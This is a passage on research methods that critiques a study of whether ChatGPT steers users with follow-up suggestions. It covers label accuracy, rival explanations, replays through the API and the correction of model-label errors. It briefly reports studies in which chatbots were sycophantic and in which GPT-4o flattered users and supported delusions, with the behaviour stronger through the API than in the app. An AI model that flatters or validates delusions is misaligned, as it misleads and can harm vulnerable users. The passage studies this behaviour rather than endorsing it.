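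The team wanted to know whether the user or ChatGPT steers a conversation. They counted a steering attempt when ChatGPT ended a reply with a follow-up question or a request for more information. GPT-4o read each reply with the user's next message and decided whether the user had followed a suggestion, had not followed it, or had not received one. For example, if ChatGPT offers to write a packing list and the user answers "Yes, please", the user has followed the suggestion. The team treated a conversation as steered if the user followed at least one suggestion, and left out conversations with only one turn.

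Over the whole period, users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns and did not follow one in 24.6%. The other 57.1% contained no suggestion. The main result is that the share of conversations with at least one followed suggestion rose from about 11% before GPT-4o's release in May 2024 to almost 50% afterwards.

The paper repeats these two figures when discussing shares of turns, but they probably refer to conversations. It also states that most cases had no suggestion throughout, which fits its total for turns (57.1%) but not for conversations (39.7%). If most turns had no suggestion, users can hardly have followed one in almost half of them.

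Two of the researchers checked the labels on 262 turns from 50 conversations, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's steering labels were correct in 75% of cases. The paper doesn't report whether the error rate varied by year or model. GPT-4o also labelled many of its own replies, and Dubois and colleagues warn that models used as graders can give higher scores to texts by similar models and to longer texts. These biases probably matter less for spotting a suggestion than for rating quality.

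When one followed suggestion is enough to count a conversation as steered, longer conversations are also more likely to be counted by mistake. If GPT-4o wrongly detected a followed suggestion in 5% of turns, it would wrongly count about 10% of two-turn conversations as steered, but 46% of twelve-turn ones.

The result also depends on the user, which is a bigger problem for a claim about the model. ChatGPT may have made more suggestions, or users may have accepted more of them. Over the whole period, ChatGPT made a suggestion in 42.9% of turns, and users followed 43% of these. The share of replies that end with a suggestion is the better measure of the model's behaviour because it doesn't depend on what the user wrote next. For the same reason, it can include one-turn conversations.

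### Rival explanations for the rise

| Explanation | What the export can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| A new system prompt | Nothing directly | Whether OpenAI told ChatGPT to make more suggestions |
| Memory | Whether the rise also appears in donors without saved memories | The effect of details ChatGPT retrieved from old chats |
| Longer conversations | Whether the rise remains when counting single replies | Whether length is a cause or a result of the suggestions |
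| New topics | Whether the rise appears within each topic | Finer differences in what users wanted |
| Changing users | Whether the same donors saw a rise | What happened to people who did not donate |
| New product features | Whether the rise remains without voice chats or tool use | Changes to the app's layout, and A/B tests |

**The system prompt** is the hardest of these to rule out. OpenAI adjusts this behaviour without renaming the model, as it did when it reduced the teasers in GPT-5.3 Instant. If OpenAI had added an instruction to offer more help on the day GPT-4o came out, the result would look exactly like an effect of the new model.

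ChatGPT's memory feature arrived only weeks before GPT-4o, so either could explain a rise in suggestions. If suggestions rose as much among donors without saved memories as among other donors, those memories are unlikely to be the main cause. Dash and colleagues found only 15 donors without saved memories, so this comparison would give only a rough answer.

**Longer conversations** offer more chances to follow a suggestion. Suppose 11% of conversations contain a followed suggestion, and every turn has the same independent chance of containing one. If conversations became twice as long, the share would rise to 1 − 0.89² = 21% with no other change. To reach 50%, they would have to be about six times as long. Karnam and colleagues found that conversations with steering did grow longer after GPT-4o, so length could explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

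**New topics** are a plausible cause because the donors' interests changed a great deal. The share of conversations about programming was 52% lower with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and the share of roleplay was 186% higher. Donors also increasingly treated ChatGPT as a companion, but this shift is far too small to explain the result. They followed a suggestion in 42.3% of conversations when they treated it as a companion and 25.3% when they treated it as an advisor. Companion turns grew only from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average donor's turns. Even if all the added companion turns had replaced advisor turns, the steering rate would have risen by only about 0.6 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it combines shares of turns with rates for conversations.

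**A change in who uses ChatGPT** could matter more. The donors' histories covered about two years on average, so the average donor started between mid-2023 and early 2024. The 11% figure therefore comes largely from people who adopted ChatGPT early. If early adopters ignore suggestions and later users accept them, the rate will rise as new people join, even if neither ChatGPT nor any individual user changes.

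Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. As a group, users began to write more complex messages and set more complex tasks, but individuals changed little. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individual users, because people who joined later had different habits from the start.

GPT-4o arrived alongside new features, including better voice conversations. Donors treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of voice turns and 13.7% of other turns. The export stores audio separately, so a researcher can repeat the analysis without the voice chats.

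### Comparing the same users, weeks and topics

One design compares each donor with themselves before and after a change, using only donors who used ChatGPT in both periods. This removes the effect of new users joining, but it can't separate the model's effect from that of anything else that changed for these people at the same time, such as the system prompt. Donors who have stayed for years may also be unusual.

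One donor's replies from the same week may carry different model slugs, such as `gpt-4` and `gpt-4o`. Comparing these replies holds the season and many features constant, but users and routers choose models for a reason. If a donor used the older model for code and the newer one for advice, the comparison is partly between code and advice. Each model may also have its own system prompt.

Replies regenerated with a different model give a closer comparison, because both models answer the same message after the same conversation. These cases are rare, and the user may have asked for the second reply because the first was bad, which would bias the comparison against the first model.

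**Matching on topic and length.** The researcher compares conversations on the same topic and of similar length. The quality of the match depends on the topic labels, which were correct in 70% of cases in InVivoGPT. Matching on final length could also remove part of the effect under study, because a suggestion can keep a conversation going. Using only the first reply of each conversation avoids this problem but leaves out later suggestions.

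In a **placebo-date test**, the researcher repeats the analysis on dates when no model changed. If suggestions rise by five points at GPT-4o's launch but by at least as much on four of 20 placebo dates, the rise at launch is not unusual. Enough suitable dates are hard to find because OpenAI updates ChatGPT often and never announces some updates. The test also can't detect a second change made on launch day.

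A new default model should produce a jump within weeks. Karnam and colleagues instead report that the share of donors with a steered conversation rose steadily after GPT-4o's release and had caught up with the share who rejected suggestions by early 2025. This could reflect a slow rollout, later updates to GPT-4o or a gradual change in users. The final months also include GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, so the replies after GPT-4o's release can't all be attributed to it.

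### Replaying stored conversations through the API

A replay comes closest to an experiment. The researcher sends a stored conversation, up to and including a user's message, to two dated model snapshots through the API, several times each because the replies vary. Both models then respond to the same users, topics and earlier turns. To test the steering result, the researcher could send donors' opening messages to a GPT-3.5 snapshot and a GPT-4o snapshot and count how many replies from each end with a suggestion.

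The main weakness of a replay is that the API lacks the app's system prompt and the donor's memories. A replay therefore shows how a model behaves outside the app, which can be very different from how it behaves inside it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in their apps and through their APIs, using identical test questions sent between March and May 2026. The study covered seven systems and nine benchmarks, and repeated every question five times. On average, the apps scored 3.4 points lower. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 4.6 points lower in the app, about as much as the 4.5-point difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API.

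The gap between app and API scores can reverse a comparison. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%). The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse in the app than through the API. In that test, the chatbot reads an account of a personal dispute and a version with the moral roles reversed, and counts as sycophantic if it sides with the writer both times.

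Adding a system prompt from the internet does not reliably make the API's answers match the app's. Wang and colleagues tried circulated prompts for five of the systems, and the average gap shrank only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, though the prompts did make the API's answers vary about as much as the app's. They could not confirm that the app and API used the same weights, so some of the gap may come from a difference between models. They had also turned memory off, so a donor's real chats could differ further from a replay.

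Longer conversations also give different results in ChatGPT and through the API. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, in ChatGPT and through the API. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and research assistants rated each reply. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API. Someone who tested only the API would have found a much larger difference between the two models than there was in ChatGPT.

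A replay also needs a dated snapshot rather than a name that always points to the newest version. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for `gpt-5-chat-latest` with another project's results from August. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. Different teams ran the tests, so differences in procedure may have contributed, but results obtained under such a name can change within weeks.

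*Challenges of Auditing* (2026) describes the difference between the app and the API as largely untested for health questions. Researchers can estimate it by sending a few hundred invented questions through both on the same day. This works only for models still available in both, and researchers cannot run a replay once the provider has withdrawn the old snapshot.

Donors' privacy also limits the choice of model for labelling. Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o partly because OpenAI already had the conversations. Sending a ChatGPT history to another company would be a new disclosure, which the consent form has to cover.

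### How wrong model labels shrink a difference

All comparisons between models depend on the model labels. Suppose model A flatters in *x* = 30% of its replies and model B in *y* = 20%. Routing or an outdated slug has mixed up some labels, so that B wrote *a* = 15% of the replies labelled "A", and A wrote *b* = 5% of those labelled "B". The observed rates are:

- "A": (1 − *a*) × *x* + *a* × *y* = 0.85 × 30% + 0.15 × 20% = 28.5%
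- "B": (1 − *b*) × *y* + *b* × *x* = 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 30% = 20.5%

The observed gap is 8 points, although the true gap is 10. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives:

observed gap = (1 − *a* − *b*) × (*x* − *y*)

The factor here is 1 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.8, so dividing the observed 8 points by 0.8 recovers the true 10. The confidence interval also has to be divided by 0.8, which widens it. If the two error shares together exceed 100%, the gap changes sign, but labels that bad would be useless. Researchers rarely know *a* and *b*, so they can report the corrected gap for several plausible values.

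Errors by the person or program rating the replies shrink the measured gap in the same way. If a rater misses 15% of the flattering replies and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the measured gap is 0.75 times the true gap. With both kinds of error, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 10 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 6 points.

The correction assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to content, so that mislabelled replies are as flattering as other replies by the model that wrote them. Routing of sensitive chats breaks this assumption. Suppose the mislabelled 15% are conversations about distress that the router passed from A to B, and that B flatters in only 5% of them. The observed rate for "A" is then 26.25%, and the observed gap is 5.75 points. Dividing by 0.8 gives 7.2 points, which is still too low. If B flattered in 60% of these conversations, the observed gap would be 14 points, larger than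 the true one.

Random label errors are a minor concern for the steering result. They would make a change at GPT-4o's launch look smaller than it was, so they can't have produced the rise. GPT-4o can't have written any replies before its launch, except perhaps a few in tests, so only the later group can contain many wrong labels.

### What an exact model record adds

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used conversations from WildChat and LMSYS to test whether people give up after a model refuses their first request. Because the logs identify the model snapshot, Kireyev could compare cases where the same model, by chance, refused one request and answered a nearly identical one. The difference in what users did next shows the effect of the refusal itself, as long as no hidden feature of the requests affects both the refusal and the user's reaction.

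WildChat's logs give the exact model name. In each group of WildChat conversations that Kireyev analysed, at least 99.7% came from one snapshot, and nearly all used the same randomness setting, so Kireyev could separate three versions of GPT-4. A refusal reduced the share of users who wrote another message by 17.4 percentage points for the March 2023 version, 13.4 for November 2023 and 9.8 for January 2024. If a ChatGPT export had stored all three under the slug `gpt-4`, an equal mix would have given a single average of about 13.5 points, with no sign of the decline.

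Even an exact record doesn't show that the model caused a change in behaviour. The same GPT-4o snapshot had an effect of 7.6 points in WildChat's general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky requests. The decline across the GPT-4 versions could therefore partly reflect different users at different times. In the largest groups, the overall refusal rate tripled during the collection period although the snapshot stayed the same, probably because users had begun to ask for different things.

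Analyses of donated archives need to treat each user as one unit, because conversations from the same person are not independent. In one GPT-3.5 sample, refusals seemed to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue, and the result was statistically significant if every conversation counted as independent. But the same people appeared many times, and some kept retrying the refused request. Treating each user as one unit made the standard error more than six times larger, and the 95% interval then ran from −5.9 to 22.2 points, which includes zero.

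WildChat records exact model names, but it can't replace donated histories because its conversations took place outside ChatGPT. Its users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they resembled the most active Copilot users and that some of the traffic came from programs repeatedly sending the same template.

### Wording a claim to fit the evidence

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
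| One conversation | "On 12 May 2026, ChatGPT offered this user a packing list." |
| Rates by month in donated histories | "In the conversations that 300 donors shared, the share with a followed suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%." |
| A rise within the same donors, larger than on placebo dates | "From mid-2024, ChatGPT made more suggestions to the same users." |
| Two slugs, same donors and weeks | "Replies labelled `gpt-4o` contained more suggestions than replies labelled `gpt-4`." |
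| A replay with dated snapshots | "Given the same messages through the API, model A made more suggestions than model B." |
| A randomised test in the app that changed only the model | "Replacing model B with model A caused ChatGPT to make more suggestions." |

The published steering result supports the wording about the 300 donors. Karnam and colleagues could test the claim about the same users with data they already have. If that test and a replay both showed a rise, they could fairly write that GPT-4o "probably contributed", provided they also mention that the system prompt is unknown. Only OpenAI could run the randomised test.

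The phrase "after the release of GPT-4o" accurately dates a change in behaviour, but many readers will think the release caused it. Adding a sentence about what else changed in those months makes that less likely.

A study of donated histories should report:

1. **Donors:** how the researchers recruited and paid them, the entry rules, and how many donors were active in each month and on both sides of the change.
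2. **Exports:** the provider, the dates of the requests, the version of the parser, and which branches and messages count as replies.
3. **Missing chats:** the estimated share and its likely effect on the result.
4. **Models:** the source of the labels, the share of replies in each grade by month, and the days left out around each change.
5. **Instructions and memory:** what the files contain, what the donors supplied and what remains unknown.
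6. **The behaviour:** its exact definition, whether the rate is per reply, conversation or user, and whether it depends on the user's reaction.
7. **The raters:** for people, how often they agreed. For a model, its version, prompt and error rates for each period and each model under study. Dubois and colleagues advise checking a sample from every label category, including cases the model did not flag, and repeating the check whenever the rating model changes.
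8. **Rival explanations:** every test the researchers ran, including placebo dates and tests that went against the claim, and the explanations they could not test.
9. **Uncertainty:** intervals that treat each user as one unit, and the result under several assumptions about wrong labels.
10. **Replays:** the snapshot, settings, system prompt, date and number of repeats.
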